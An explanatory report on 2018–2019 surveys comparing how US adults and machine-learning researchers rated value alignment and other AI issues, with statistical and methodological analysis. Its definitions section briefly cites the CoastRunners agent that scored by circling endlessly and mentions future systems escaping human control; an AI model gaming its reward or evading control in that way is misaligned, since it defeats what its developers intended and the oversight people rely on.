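# How the public and machine-learning researchers rate value alignment and other ethical issues in AI: the survey evidence

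## What the surveys measure and whom they ask

In surveys from 2018 and 2019, machine-learning researchers rated "value alignment", which means getting AI systems to act on the values people want them to have, as less important than the US public did. Machine learning (ML) is the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, and almost all current AI is based on it. In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe asked a national sample of US adults about thirteen issues that AI raises (*U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). In 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues asked people who had published at two leading ML conferences about the same issues (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). The researchers read only a one-line description of each issue, without the explanations that the public had read.

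The public and the researchers may have understood the surveys' terms differently, and they were recruited in very different ways. Both points affect how strongly the gap between their answers supports the obvious explanation, that people who understand the technology see less to fear in it.

People compare the groups because each influences AI in its own way. Researchers build the technology and, as Zhang and colleagues point out, are well placed to notice new risks, develop fixes and choose which employers they work for. Sometimes they act together. In 2018 some 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a computer-vision project of the US Department of Defense, and Google decided not to renew its contract. The public lives with the technology and elects the politicians who regulate it. American public opinion has already shaped policy on immigration, trade and climate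 change, and Zhang and Dafoe expected its influence on AI policy to grow in the same way.

### What "value alignment" means

Specialists treat value alignment as a research problem about what an AI system ends up pursuing. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divides it into the technical problem of how to build values into a system so that it reliably does what it should, and the normative problem of which values to build in and who gets to choose them.

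One of his examples of the technical part is the computer game CoastRunners. Developers trained an AI agent to maximise its score, expecting it to race to the finish. Instead, the agent scored highly by going round in circles and never finished the race. It pursued exactly the target it had learned, but that target was a poor stand-in for what the developers wanted.

A better target is hard to specify. Gabriel distinguishes systems that align with a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences (what the person's choices show), ideal preferences (roughly, what the person would want with fuller information and reflection), interests, or values. These can easily conflict. King Midas got what he asked for, but not what he wanted, when everything he touched turned to gold. A system that served a user's intentions perfectly would help a user who intended to harm someone.

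Specialists also disagree about what kind of problem alignment is. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, find three ideas under the one name:

- **Task reliability:** the system does what its developers or users want it to do, such as following instructions or describing an image accurately.
- **Social judiciousness:** the system, in the setting where people use it, does not create or worsen harmful trends in society. A recommendation system that maximises clicks just as its designers wished can still fail here, if it polarises its users.
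- **Takeover avoidance:** a future, highly capable system does not work towards goals that conflict with human interests and escape human control.

These ideas can conflict. Most people would welcome a language model that makes up fewer facts. But a researcher worried about AI takeover may object to that work unless it comes with specific countermeasures, because it makes the system more competent, and so more dangerous if its goals are bad. Jha and colleagues want researchers to be open about these differences when they speak to non-technical audiences. Survey designers also have reason to specify which idea they mean, since two respondents can give the same rating while thinking of different problems.

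Not every ML researcher specializes in alignment, so it would be a mistake to treat a survey of ML researchers as a survey of people who study it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or work experience in ML and asked how well they knew various concepts. A third had never heard of "the AI alignment problem" or knew nothing about it beyond the name, compared with 2% for logistic regression, a standard statistical method. The exact share means little because the sample was small and only about a tenth of the people he emailed replied.

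Zhang and Dafoe described the issue to their respondents as making sure AI systems are "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values". They explained that AI systems will increasingly make decisions without human input, and could unintentionally go against the values of their users, "such as physically harming people". A respondent with no background in the field could reasonably picture a factory robot that injures a worker, and rate that. The words "safe" and "trustworthy" also matter, because someone who has never thought about what goals an AI system pursues can still feel strongly that products should be safe.

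*ValueCompass* (2024) offers some evidence on how non-specialists think about value alignment. It asked participants about AI and human values and let them answer in their own words. Many dismissed values such as wealth, health or an exciting life as irrelevant to AI, saying that "AI is coded" and has no feelings. Twenty-eight argued that AI should stay subordinate to humans. Participants also wanted it to be neutral and to form no opinions of its own. These views about control and neutrality overlap only partly with the research problem. Survey researchers also use the term "alignment" in other ways. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), with 1,800 respondents in Germany and 1,756 in the United States, approaches alignment through moderating what AI models are allowed to output.

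### Safety, ethics and extinction

Many surveys never mention alignment and ask about a related subject, which readers then treat as a stand-in for it. The most closely related subject is AI safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a safe system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". This definition covers more than alignment. For example, a chatbot that helps a criminal write malware is unsafe, even though it is in one sense aligned because it does what its user wants.

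Surveys define AI safety differently. Zhang and colleagues told researchers that the field aims to make AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following the operator's intentions. Their examples were making algorithms interpretable to humans, making systems robust to unfamiliar or hostile inputs, and making sure that a system's behaviour matches what its operator truly intends. Only the last of these is alignment. A 2016 survey of researchers defined AI safety as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI rather than improving its capabilities, and its examples included long-term existential risks and policy research. A researcher could therefore consistently want more AI safety work under one definition but not under the other.

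AI ethics developed separately from AI safety. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), AI ethics formed around the principles of fairness, transparency, privacy, sustainability and accountability, with special attention to the communities that AI affects. AI safety began with a focus on alignment. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 3,555 papers from the two fields. Ethics papers dealt more with injustice and tangible harms, while safety papers mostly tried to anticipate risks from future AI capabilities. Papers in both fields raised concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. But when the two researchers had a language model score the papers, it classified 95% of them as disengaged from the other field's concerns.

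A person who rates hiring bias or data privacy as very important has expressed a view on AI ethics, but we can't infer their view on alignment from it. However, anyone who holds the "social judiciousness" idea of alignment would count much of AI ethics as part of alignment.

Unlike all of these, extinction is an outcome, whereas alignment is a property of a system. Misalignment can be trivial, as in the boat game, and AI could contribute to a catastrophe without being misaligned with its user, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. A question about the chance that AI wipes out humanity therefore leaves out most misalignment and includes some risks that don't involve it. Zhang and Dafoe kept the two apart by listing critical systems failures as a separate item, with a warning that accidents in military or infrastructure systems might kill a tenth or more of all humans.

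### Whom the surveys ask

In an invented example, a town has 10,000 adults, half of them under 45. A pollster wants to know how important the town's adults think value alignment is, on a scale from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important). She chooses 500 people to invite from the town's register of adults. The list she chooses from is called the *sampling frame*. Of the 500, 100 answer, which is a *response rate* of 20%.

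Of those 100, only 30 are under 45. Their average, or *mean rating*, is 2.0, and the mean of the 70 older respondents is 2.6. The mean of all 100 answers is 2.42, which is closer to the older group's mean because more of them replied. The pollster corrects this by *weighting* the answers, counting each younger person's answer about 1.67 times and each older person's about 0.71 times, so that each age group makes up half the total, as it does in the town. The weighted mean is 2.30.

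Another sample of 100 people would have given a slightly different mean. The *standard error* measures how much the mean would vary by chance between such samples. For a simple random sample, it is the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual answers) divided by the square root of the number of answers. If the standard deviation within each age group is 0.8, the standard error of the weighted mean is about 0.09. Pollsters usually report a margin of about two standard errors on each side of the mean, which here gives a range of roughly 2.13 to 2.47.

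Now suppose that a sample of conference authors has a mean of 2.10, with a standard error of 0.05. The gap between the groups is 0.20, and its standard error is the square root of 0.09² + 0.05², or about 0.10. The gap is therefore about twice its standard error, which is around the point where researchers stop attributing a difference to chance. These standard errors don't account for non-response bias, the error that arises if the people who ignored the invitation hold different views from those who answered.

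The polling company YouGov conducted Zhang and Dafoe's survey. It used a large government survey to draw up a target sample that resembled the US adult population, then looked in its own online panel for people who matched the target on gender, age, race and education. It interviewed 2,387 people, kept 2,000, and weighted their answers on those traits and others, including how people had voted in the 2016 presidential election. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, recruits its panel by writing to randomly chosen home addresses. For its report *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, 5,410 panel members answered in August 2024, 91% of those invited. The response rate falls to 3% when everyone who had declined to join the panel or had since left it is counted.

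No register of AI researchers exists, so survey teams build their own lists from conference programmes. Zhang and colleagues emailed 3,030 people who had papers accepted at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main ML conferences, and 524 of them (17%) completed at least part of the survey. Pew Research Center used a wider range of conferences for its expert survey. It listed authors and speakers at 21 conferences, on subjects from technical research to AI in finance and the ethics of AI, and kept the 8,377 who seemed to live in the United States. Pew found email addresses for 7,933 of them, and 1,013 eligible people (about 13%) answered. The first invitations had brought in so few replies that Pew paused the survey, rewrote the invitation and added a $25 gift card.

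Non-response is harder to correct for in the expert surveys than in the public ones, even though the expert surveys have higher response rates (17% against 3%). Pollsters know how many American adults are over 65 or have a degree, so they can weight a low response to match the population, at least on those traits. Brian Kennedy, a senior researcher at Pew, explains in Pew Research Center's *Why and how we compared the public's views of artificial intelligence* that there is no definitive source on the make-up of AI experts. Pew therefore left the expert answers unweighted and warns that they represent only the experts who responded.

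### Importance, likelihood, worry and policy

Headlines about how "concerned" people are tend to confuse four things that a survey can measure: how important respondents think an issue is, how likely they think a harm is, how worried they feel, and what they think somebody should do.

Zhang and Dafoe measured the first two separately. For each issue, respondents chose one of seven bands, from under 5% to over 95%, for the probability that it would affect large numbers of people within ten years. They answered once for the United States and once for the world, then rated how important it was for tech companies and governments to manage the issue carefully. Respondents rated critical systems failures as less important than value alignment, even though the description of critical systems failures included mass deaths and that of value alignment included physical harm to users. Zhang and Dafoe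 conclude that people discount an issue's importance when they think it improbable. That seems plausible, but it remains an inference because they did not ask respondents separately how bad each harm would be.

Their importance question also includes a policy view, because it names who should manage the issues. Someone who thinks a danger is grave, but that companies and governments can do little about it, has reason to give it a low score. Zhang and colleagues suspected this had happened with US-China competition over AI, which researchers rated far below every other issue.

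A person can think a harm is both likely and important without worrying about it, because it seems far off or because other people are dealing with it. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) separates the measures further, with questions on likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value, so respondents can indicate that they expect AI to be both dangerous and worth having.

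In Field's survey of experts, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them. Those shares add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements. The two answers are compatible, because a risk can be smaller than people say and still deserve attention from the people best able to reduce it.

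Policy questions are further complicated because they often ask about a change from the present. Zhang and colleagues asked how much priority AI safety research should get "relative to today", on a scale from −2 (much less) to 2 (much more). A researcher who thought the work was vital but already well funded would answer "about the same" and score zero.

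## Thirteen issues rated by researchers and by the US public

ML researchers and members of the US public both rated how important it is for tech companies and governments to manage each issue carefully over the next ten years. The scale ran from 0 ("not at all important") through 1 ("not too important") and 2 ("somewhat important") to 3 ("very important"), with an "I don't know" option.

The survey of the US public came first, between 6 and 14 June 2018. Zhang and Dafoe asked each of their 2,000 respondents to rate the importance of five of the thirteen issues, chosen at random. This produced 10,000 ratings, between 738 and 807 for each issue.

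Zhang and colleagues asked researchers about the same thirteen issues between 16 September and 13 October 2019, about fifteen months after the public survey. Zhang and Dafoe worked on both surveys. The scale had the same four labelled points, but researchers answered on a slider that also allowed values in between. The team invited researchers who had published at the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, and people who had published there in 2015 and answered an earlier survey in 2016. One respondent in ten won a $250 gift card.

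Of the 524 researchers who responded, 430 answered the importance question. Each rated five randomly chosen issues, so each issue received between 147 and 179 ratings. The researchers' averages therefore have standard errors about twice as large as the public's.

Because respondents were assigned issues at random, the people in each group who rated value alignment should resemble those who rated any other issue. Differences between issues within one group are therefore easier to interpret than differences between the groups, which also reflect two separate surveys with different explanations of the issues.

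Zhang and colleagues published the averages for both groups. The table lists them in the researchers' order of importance, with standard errors in brackets. A minus sign in the last column means researchers rated the issue lower than the public did.

| Issue | Researchers | Number asked | US public | Number asked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in criminal justice | 2.59 (0.05) | 167 | 2.53 (0.03) | 778 | +0.06 |
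| Safety of autonomous vehicles | 2.58 (0.05) | 165 | 2.56 (0.02) | 796 | +0.02 |
| Critical AI systems failures | 2.57 (0.05) | 179 | 2.47 (0.03) | 778 | +0.10 |
| Data privacy | 2.55 (0.05) | 177 | 2.62 (0.03) | 807 | −0.07 |
| Surveillance | 2.53 (0.05) | 172 | 2.56 (0.03) | 784 | −0.03 |
| Fake and harmful content online | 2.47 (0.05) | 157 | 2.53 (0.03) | 741 | −0.06 |
| Autonomous weapons | 2.47 (0.06) | 157 | 2.58 (0.02) | 757 | −0.11 |
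| Disease diagnosis | 2.45 (0.05) | 147 | 2.52 (0.03) | 767 | −0.07 |
| Cyber attacks | 2.40 (0.05) | 176 | 2.59 (0.02) | 745 | −0.19 |
| **Value alignment** | **2.35 (0.06)** | **156** | **2.55 (0.03)** | **783** | **−0.20** |
| Technological unemployment | 2.27 (0.06) | 168 | 2.50 (0.03) | 738 | −0.23 |
| Bias in hiring | 2.18 (0.06) | 170 | 2.54 (0.03) | 760 | −0.36 |
| US–China competition | 1.77 (0.07) | 159 | 2.52 (0.03) | 766 | −0.75 |

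The counts include people who answered "I don't know", for whom both teams substituted an overall average. This barely affects the results. Zhang and Dafoe report in *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), their longer account of the public survey, that 112 of the 783 people asked about value alignment gave this answer. The average among the other 671 is also 2.55.

### The gap on value alignment

Researchers gave value alignment an average rating of 2.35, ranking it tenth of the thirteen issues. The public gave it 2.55, ranking it sixth. These ranks exaggerate the difference between the groups because the public's ratings are so close together. Only 0.15 points separate the public's highest-rated issue from its lowest, and value alignment would have fallen from sixth to eleventh if its rating had been 0.04 points lower.

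The averages are more informative. The difference between them is 2.35 − 2.55 = −0.20, with a standard error of √(0.06² + 0.03²), or about 0.067, and a 95% interval of about −0.33 to −0.07. The gap is about three times its standard error. If the two populations had the same average, samples of this size would produce a gap at least this large about three times in a thousand.

That figure is calculated as if value alignment were the only comparison. There were thirteen, so a gap this large was more likely to appear somewhere by chance. The Bonferroni correction, which is simple and rather strict, multiplies the probability by thirteen, to about 4%. This is below the conventional 5% threshold, but close enough that rounding in the published figures could put it on either side. Chance is therefore an unlikely but not negligible explanation for the gap.

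The 0.20-point gap between the groups is roughly a quarter of the standard deviation within each group, which social scientists usually call small. The researchers' standard deviation is about 0.75, calculated by multiplying their standard error of 0.06 by the square root of 156. For the public, Zhang and Dafoe published the full spread of answers. On value alignment, 56% said "very important", 20% "somewhat important", 7% "not too important" and 2% "not at all important", while 15% did not know. Among those who gave a rating, the standard deviation is about 0.72.

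To picture a gap of this size, imagine 100 researchers and 100 members of the public who all answer either "somewhat important" or "very important". An average of 2.35 means that 35 of the researchers chose "very important", and an average of 2.55 means that 55 of the public did. The gap is what would appear if a fifth of the people in one group moved down a single step. Or suppose that someone picks one researcher and one member of the public at random. If ratings followed a bell curve, the member of the public would give the higher rating about 57 times in 100, when a coin toss would give 50. (Real ratings bunch at the top of the scale, so this is only a rough guide.)

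On average, these researchers rated value alignment closer to "somewhat" than to "very" important, and the public rated it about halfway between the two. Both groups thought that companies and governments should manage the issue carefully, so the researchers did not dismiss it.

Members of the public disagreed with one another far more than they disagreed with the researchers. Zhang and Dafoe found that 85% of Americans older than 73 considered each of the thirteen issues very important, compared with 40% of those younger than 38. In an analysis that controlled for age and other traits, people with a degree in computer science or engineering also rated the issues lower than people without one. Only 195 people in the sample had such a degree, but their answers are some evidence that technical training goes with lower ratings even when everyone reads the same explanations.

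However, they gave lower ratings to every issue, not just value alignment. Similarly, leaving out value alignment and the outlying item on US–China competition, the researchers rated the other eleven issues about 0.09 points lower than the public on average. That is a little under half of the gap on value alignment, so a good part of that gap may just reflect researchers giving lower scores in general.

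### Where else the groups differed

Researchers rated ten of the thirteen issues lower than the public did. The gap between the groups was at least about three times its standard error for five issues: US–China competition, hiring bias, technological unemployment, value alignment and cyber attacks. For the other eight, it was less than twice its standard error. Both groups put data privacy, surveillance and the safety of autonomous vehicles among their five most important issues.

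Zhang and colleagues name value alignment, technological unemployment and hiring bias as issues that researchers rated significantly lower than the public did, and they treat US–China competition separately. They don't mention cyber attacks, although the gap there is almost the same size as the one on value alignment (0.19 against 0.20) and has a smaller standard error. Few people would conclude from the cyber attack ratings that ML researchers don't take hacking seriously, and the alignment ratings are no better evidence that they don't take alignment seriously.

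The gap on US–China competition is nearly four times as large, but the two groups rated different things. The public rated preventing "escalation of a U.S.-China AI arms race", after reading that such a race could end in rapid, automated escalation involving nuclear weapons. Researchers rated "reducing risks from US-China competition over AI", with no mention of an arms race or nuclear weapons. The unemployment item was also unusual, because it concerned guaranteeing a good standard of living for people who lose their jobs to automation. A researcher could expect AI to destroy many jobs and still think that the welfare system should handle this guarantee, leaving little for tech companies to manage.

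Researchers' ratings of the two items about bias depended on the setting. Both items used the phrase "ensure fairness and transparency in AI used in", followed by either "hiring" or "criminal justice". Researchers rated criminal justice highest of all thirteen issues, at 2.59, and hiring second from bottom, at 2.18. The public rated the two almost identically (2.53 and 2.54). Since researchers rated criminal justice so highly, their low score for hiring can't mean that they were unconcerned about biased algorithms. They may have thought that an unfair prison sentence was worse than an unfair job rejection, or that employers were less likely to rely on AI, but nobody asked them why.

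Researchers put the safety of autonomous vehicles second and critical AI systems failures third, both more than 0.2 points above value alignment. So a lack of concern about safety is also unlikely to explain why they rated value alignment lower.

Zhang and colleagues compared researchers' ratings of each issue with their ratings of a baseline issue, correcting for the number of comparisons. They name critical failures as the baseline, but their coefficients fit autonomous vehicles. This hardly matters, because the two issues' average ratings differ by 0.01. Only four issues rated significantly below the baseline, and value alignment was one of them. Researchers therefore rated value alignment below at least one very concrete safety issue, and this result doesn't depend on any comparison with the public.

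Researchers gave critical failures a rating of 2.57, and the public gave them 2.47, its lowest rating for any issue. The data are too weak to show that researchers worried more than the public about AI catastrophes. The gap of 0.10 has a standard error of about 0.058, so its 95% interval runs from about −0.01 to +0.21 and includes zero.

The two groups also read very different descriptions. The public read about the death of a tenth or more of humanity, while the researchers were given the examples of "a multi-day regional power outage or a trillion dollar market crash". A regional power cut is far less terrible, but much easier to imagine happening within ten years.

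That matters if people give lower ratings to improbable issues, as Zhang and Dafoe suspected. Their respondents thought critical failures somewhat less likely than problems with value alignment. On average, they put the chance that critical failures would affect large numbers of Americans within ten years at about 54%, compared with about 60% for value alignment (using the midpoint of each probability band). If researchers also gave lower ratings to improbable issues, the milder examples could have raised their rating for critical failures even if they were no more worried than the public.

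None of this weakens the comparison among the researchers' own ratings, because they rated randomly assigned issues, read a single line about each, and used the same slider for all of them. They rated two kinds of AI accident above value alignment, which is hard to reconcile with a general indifference to safety.

It is less clear what did lower their rating for value alignment. Read literally, the item's aim of "safe, trustworthy" systems covers much of the other two safety items, because an AI system that crashes a car or blacks out a region is not safe. Yet researchers rated this broad aim below both of those items. They may have taken the phrase to mean something narrower, such as the research problem that specialists call alignment, and doubted that it would matter much within ten years. Or they may have found it vague, since it names no particular harm, while a car crash or a power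 cut is easy to picture. The ratings fit both explanations, but the two have quite different implications for how worried researchers were about alignment.

### Trust in the organisations that shape AI

The groups disagreed much more over whom to trust with AI. Both rated a random selection of organisations from 0 (no trust or confidence) to 3 (a great deal), but the questions differed. Researchers imagined each organisation "in a position to strongly shape the development and use of advanced AI" and said how much they would trust it to do so in the best interests of the public. Zhang and Dafoe asked the public how much confidence they had in organisations to *develop* AI and, separately, to *manage* its development and use.

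The table gives the public's answers about managing AI, except for the US military, which appeared only in the question about developing it. The researchers' figure for the US military covers only those who worked in the United States.

| Organisation | Researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Non-governmental scientific organisations | 2.12 | 1.35 |
| Intergovernmental research organisations, such as CERN | 2.08 | 1.27 |
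| Partnership on AI (companies, academics and civil society groups) | 1.89 | 1.35 |
| United Nations | 1.74 | 1.06 |
| Microsoft | 1.43 | 1.24 |
| Google | 1.35 | 1.20 |
| Apple | 1.05 | 1.20 |
| US federal government | 0.94 | 1.05 |
| Amazon | 0.88 | 1.24 |
| US military | 0.73 | 1.56 |
| Facebook | 0.58 | 0.91 |

The US military scored 0.73 among researchers working in the United States and 1.56 among the public. Only 56 researchers rated it, but the gap of 0.83 points is nearly eight times its standard error and about four times as large as the gap on value alignment. The United Nations scored higher among researchers (1.74) than among the public (1.06). The different questions could explain some of both gaps, but a general habit of giving high or low scores could not have produced both, because they run in opposite directions.

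Nationality doesn't seem to explain the UN result, even though about a third of the researchers worked in Europe and the public sample was entirely American. Researchers who worked in the United States gave the UN 1.77, almost the same as researchers overall, though many researchers in the United States grew up elsewhere. The public's confidence in the military probably has little to do with AI. Zhang and colleagues cite a separate poll in which 83% of US adults had at least a fair amount of confidence in the military to act in the public's best interests.

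Distrust of the tech companies and governments that would manage these issues is not a promising explanation for why researchers rated value alignment lower than the public did. The two groups gave the US government similar trust scores. Researchers trusted Microsoft and Google slightly more than the public did, and Apple, Amazon and Facebook less.

Both groups trusted Facebook least of the American companies. The public survey took place two months after Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, testified to Congress about Cambridge Analytica, a firm that had obtained data on Facebook users. The scandal can't fully explain the distrust, because Zhang and Dafoe had found the same distrust in a pilot survey in July 2017.

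### Opinion in 2018 and 2019

All of these answers date from a time when far fewer people had knowingly used AI. In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe asked roughly a quarter of their respondents which technologies use AI. Most chose virtual assistants, driverless cars and robots that interact with people, but only 36% chose Google Search and 29% Google Translate, although both relied on AI.

The public rated these issues as highly important but did not see AI as one of the world's greatest dangers. At the start of the same survey, respondents judged how likely and how damaging various global risks were, drawn from a list of fifteen. They rated the harmful consequences of AI among the less likely and less damaging risks, well behind natural disasters, extreme weather and cyber attacks. The importance question did not ask respondents to weigh the issues against each other, so they could rate every issue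 as very important.

The field changed between the two surveys. OpenAI was a non-profit when the public answered and a "capped-profit" company by the time the researchers did. In 2019 it was releasing its GPT-2 language model in stages because it feared that people would misuse the full version. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that their results captured researchers' views at one point in time, while the field's norms were still changing. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November of that year, three years after the last researcher had answered.

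## Whether the two sets of ratings can be compared number for number

Researchers rated value alignment 0.20 points lower than the public did, on a scale from 0 to 3. That number measures a difference of opinion only if both groups answered the same question and meant the same thing by "somewhat important" and "very important". The questions were similar, but they differed in ways that could plausibly change an average by 0.1 points.

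### The two questionnaires side by side

The table compares what each group saw, using the questionnaires that Zhang and Dafoe and Zhang and colleagues published.

| | US public | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | June 2018 | September and October 2019 |
| Lead-in | "We would like you to consider some potential policy issues related to AI" | None |
| Display | Five issues, one at a time | Five issues, as a list |
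| Alignment item | "Make sure AI systems are safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values", then two sentences of explanation | The same words, with no explanation |
| Questions just before the rating | How likely the issue is to affect large numbers of people, in the US and then worldwide | None about the issue |
| Importance question | How important it is for "tech companies and governments to carefully manage the following challenge" | The same, with "issues" instead of "challenge" |
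| Answers | Four labelled options | A slider with the same four labels, adjustable to one decimal place |
| "I don't know" | Available; the analysts substituted an average | The same |

Six of the thirteen issues, including value alignment, had identical headings in both surveys. Four others had trivial differences in wording, such as "make sure" instead of "ensure". The headings for US–China competition, critical systems failures and autonomous weapons differed in substance. On weapons, the public rated a ban on their use, while researchers rated treaties to prevent their misuse. Someone who wants the army to keep such weapons could support the treaties but oppose the ban.

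Alignment is one of the better-matched items, and the differences are mostly in the wording and questions around it. The mention of physical harm and the questions about likelihood probably raised the public's ratings. Someone who had just put the chance of widespread effects at 70% might hesitate to call the issue unimportant. But an explanation can lower a rating if its example seems far-fetched.

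Earlier questions may also have affected the ratings. In the public questionnaire, the thirteen issues come after a question on whether AI, robots or both "require careful management". About 82% of respondents agreed that they do, and the importance question used nearly the same phrase, so people who like to be consistent would have had a reason to give high ratings. The public also rated its confidence in various organisations before rating the issues, whereas researchers rated the issues first. The researchers' survey also included forecasts of AI progress and questions about where they would like to work. The published questionnaire covers only the governance questions, so it doesn't show whether the forecasts came before them.

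The public's averages may be so close together partly because people saw the issues one at a time, which gave them less reason to compare issues and mark one down. Researchers saw five issues in a list and could easily compare them.

The slider could also have shifted the averages. If ten researchers set it to 3.0, 3.0, 2.9, 2.8, 2.7, 2.6, 2.3, 2.0, 1.4 and 0.8, their average would be 2.35. If they had to choose the nearest labelled option instead, six would answer 3, two would answer 2 and two would answer 1, for an average of 2.40. In this invented example, the slider accounts for a quarter of the gap on alignment, though other sets of answers would move the average the other way. Only Zhang and colleagues could check the real effect, by rounding the researchers' answers, because they withheld individual answers to protect respondents' privacy.

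The treatment of "I don't know" is less of a worry. Members of the public who gave this answer on alignment may have cared less about it than the average substituted for their answers implies. But they would have to average about 1.2, close to "not too important", to eliminate the gap between the public and researchers, assuming that the researchers who didn't know resembled those who gave a rating.

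Finally, the surveys were fifteen months apart, so we cannot tell whether a difference in ratings reflects a difference between the groups or a change over time. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports the forecasting part of the researcher survey, a technical error also left some questions out for part of the sample, and a corrected survey followed in March 2020. Zhang and colleagues give only the 2019 dates for the governance questions, so the error may have affected only other parts of the survey.

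### Three questions in one

Survey methodologists call a question double-barrelled when it asks about two things but allows only one answer. The alignment item covers three: whether AI systems are safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values.

Suppose a respondent would rate safety 3, trustworthiness 2 and alignment 1 if asked about each separately. For a single item covering all three, she could reasonably answer 3 because safety matters most to her, 2 because that is the average, or 1 because she thinks alignment distinguishes this item from the others. If researchers tended to answer in one way and the public in another, their averages would differ even if their opinions were identical.

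The public and the researchers had different reasons to focus on only one part of the item. Zhang and Dafoe point out that the text they showed the public combined "an abstract description of the alignment problem" with what sounds like harm to individuals, which is a matter of safety. Researchers saw only the heading, and some may have focused on its last four words.

Neither group saw the label "value alignment", which comes from the charts. Both rated a twelve-word phrase in which only the last four words concern alignment. A headline saying that researchers rate value alignment lower than the public does is therefore about ratings of that whole phrase.

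The two groups may disagree even more about some parts of the item than about the item as a whole. If everyone averaged the three parts, and each group rated safe AI systems as highly as it rated safe autonomous vehicles (2.58 for researchers and 2.56 for the public), the other two parts would have to average about 2.24 among researchers and 2.55 among the public, a gap of roughly 0.3. Nobody knows whether people answered this way, and other assumptions would make the gap smaller. Only separate questions about the three parts could show how large it is.

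### Doubts about companies and governments

Respondents could also give alignment a low score because they doubt that "tech companies and governments" are the right ones to manage it. Zhang and colleagues offer this explanation only for US–China competition, where it makes sense because the two governments are the competitors.

It makes less sense to say that companies and governments have nothing useful to do about alignment, because tech companies build the systems that need aligning. Later in the same survey, a majority of the researchers wanted AI safety research to be a higher priority, in answer to a question that named the tech industry and governments among those who might prioritize it. The survey's definition of AI safety included alignment, so most of the researchers presumably thought companies and governments could do something useful about it.

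The researchers' other ratings support the same conclusion. Companies and governments collect personal data and run surveillance systems, so a researcher who doubted their good faith also had good reason to doubt that they would protect privacy. Yet researchers rated data privacy at 2.55 and surveillance at 2.53, well above alignment.

One comparison does support the explanation. Researchers with a first degree from China rated alignment at 2.53, against 2.19 for those with one from the United States. The gap was similar for US–China competition (2.26 against 1.90). The China-educated group did not score higher by as much on any of the other eleven issues. That group also trusted both Chinese and Western tech companies more, as expected if trust in the managers raises the ratings.

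However, only 23 China-educated and 31 US-educated researchers rated alignment, and the difference between their ratings is slightly less than twice its standard error. The two groups surely differ in many ways besides trust. Researchers in industry, who are closer to the companies concerned, gave alignment almost the same rating as those in universities (2.38 against 2.36). Doubts about companies and governments may have lowered some scores, but they explain the overall rating poorly.

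### Using the same scale differently

Even a perfectly worded question can give misleading results if the two groups use the answer options differently. Suppose we could measure concern about an issue from 0 to 100. Members of the public choose "very important" above 60, while researchers, who are used to ranking problems, choose it only above 75. A researcher and a member of the public who are both at 70 would then give different answers despite being equally concerned.

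Statisticians call it *differential item functioning* when people with the same opinion answer a question differently because they belong to different groups. If a question and its scale work the same way in both groups, the question has *measurement invariance*. Researchers need measurement invariance before they can read a difference between two averages as a difference in opinion.

Comparing the ratings number for number assumes that both groups understand the question and use the rating scale in the same way. *A Meeting Report*, an account of a 2018 conference at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), notes that formal tests very often reject this assumption when surveys compare countries. These tests usually need several questions about the same attitude, to check whether the answers fit together in the same way in each group. The 2018 and 2019 surveys had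 a single item on alignment, so nobody can run such a test on it.

Zhang and Dafoe warn against taking their respondents' likelihood estimates literally. The estimates for the fifteen global risks implied that about eight would happen within ten years, each seriously harming at least a tenth of humanity. One explanation the researchers offer is that people spread their answers around the middle option, 40–60%. The importance ratings used a different scale, but the same people gave them, so those ratings may need similar caution.

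King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, proposed correcting for such habits with *anchoring vignettes*, which are short descriptions of imaginary people. Respondents rate themselves, then rate the imaginary people on the same scale. Everyone reads the same descriptions, so if two groups rate the imaginary people differently, they must be using the scale differently. Analysts can then adjust the self-ratings with a simple recoding or a statistical model. In surveys from several countries, King and colleagues found that ignoring the problem could lead to badly wrong conclusions.

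A survey about AI could describe Ana, who wants companies to test AI systems before selling them but would not accept higher prices to make that happen. Respondents would rate how important AI safety is to Ana and then to themselves. Suppose a researcher gives both Ana and himself a 2, and a member of the public gives both Ana and herself a 3. Their own ratings are a point apart, but the recoding would treat them as equal because both see themselves as being as concerned as Ana.

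Critics have questioned the two assumptions behind this method, which *Slipping Anchor?* (2009) sets out and proposes ways to test:

- **Vignette equivalence:** everyone understands the description in the same way. This would fail if researchers knew that testing AI systems is slow and expensive, and so took Ana to be more demanding than the public did.
- **Response consistency:** people judge the imaginary person and themselves by the same standard. This would fail if respondents were quick to call Ana's concern shallow but generous about their own.

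When the team behind that work published its tests on older people in England, who had rated their own physical and mental functioning, both assumptions failed. (A weaker test did not reject response consistency for mental functioning.)

Testing response consistency in this way requires objective measures to compare with the self-ratings. These exist for health but not for concern about AI. An experiment by Kapteyn, Smith and colleagues, in *Anchoring Vignettes and Response Consistency*, suggests a test that doesn't need them. People described and rated their own health, and in a later interview they rated vignettes that were descriptions of themselves. If they are consistent, the two ratings should match. An AI survey could do the same with people's opinions.

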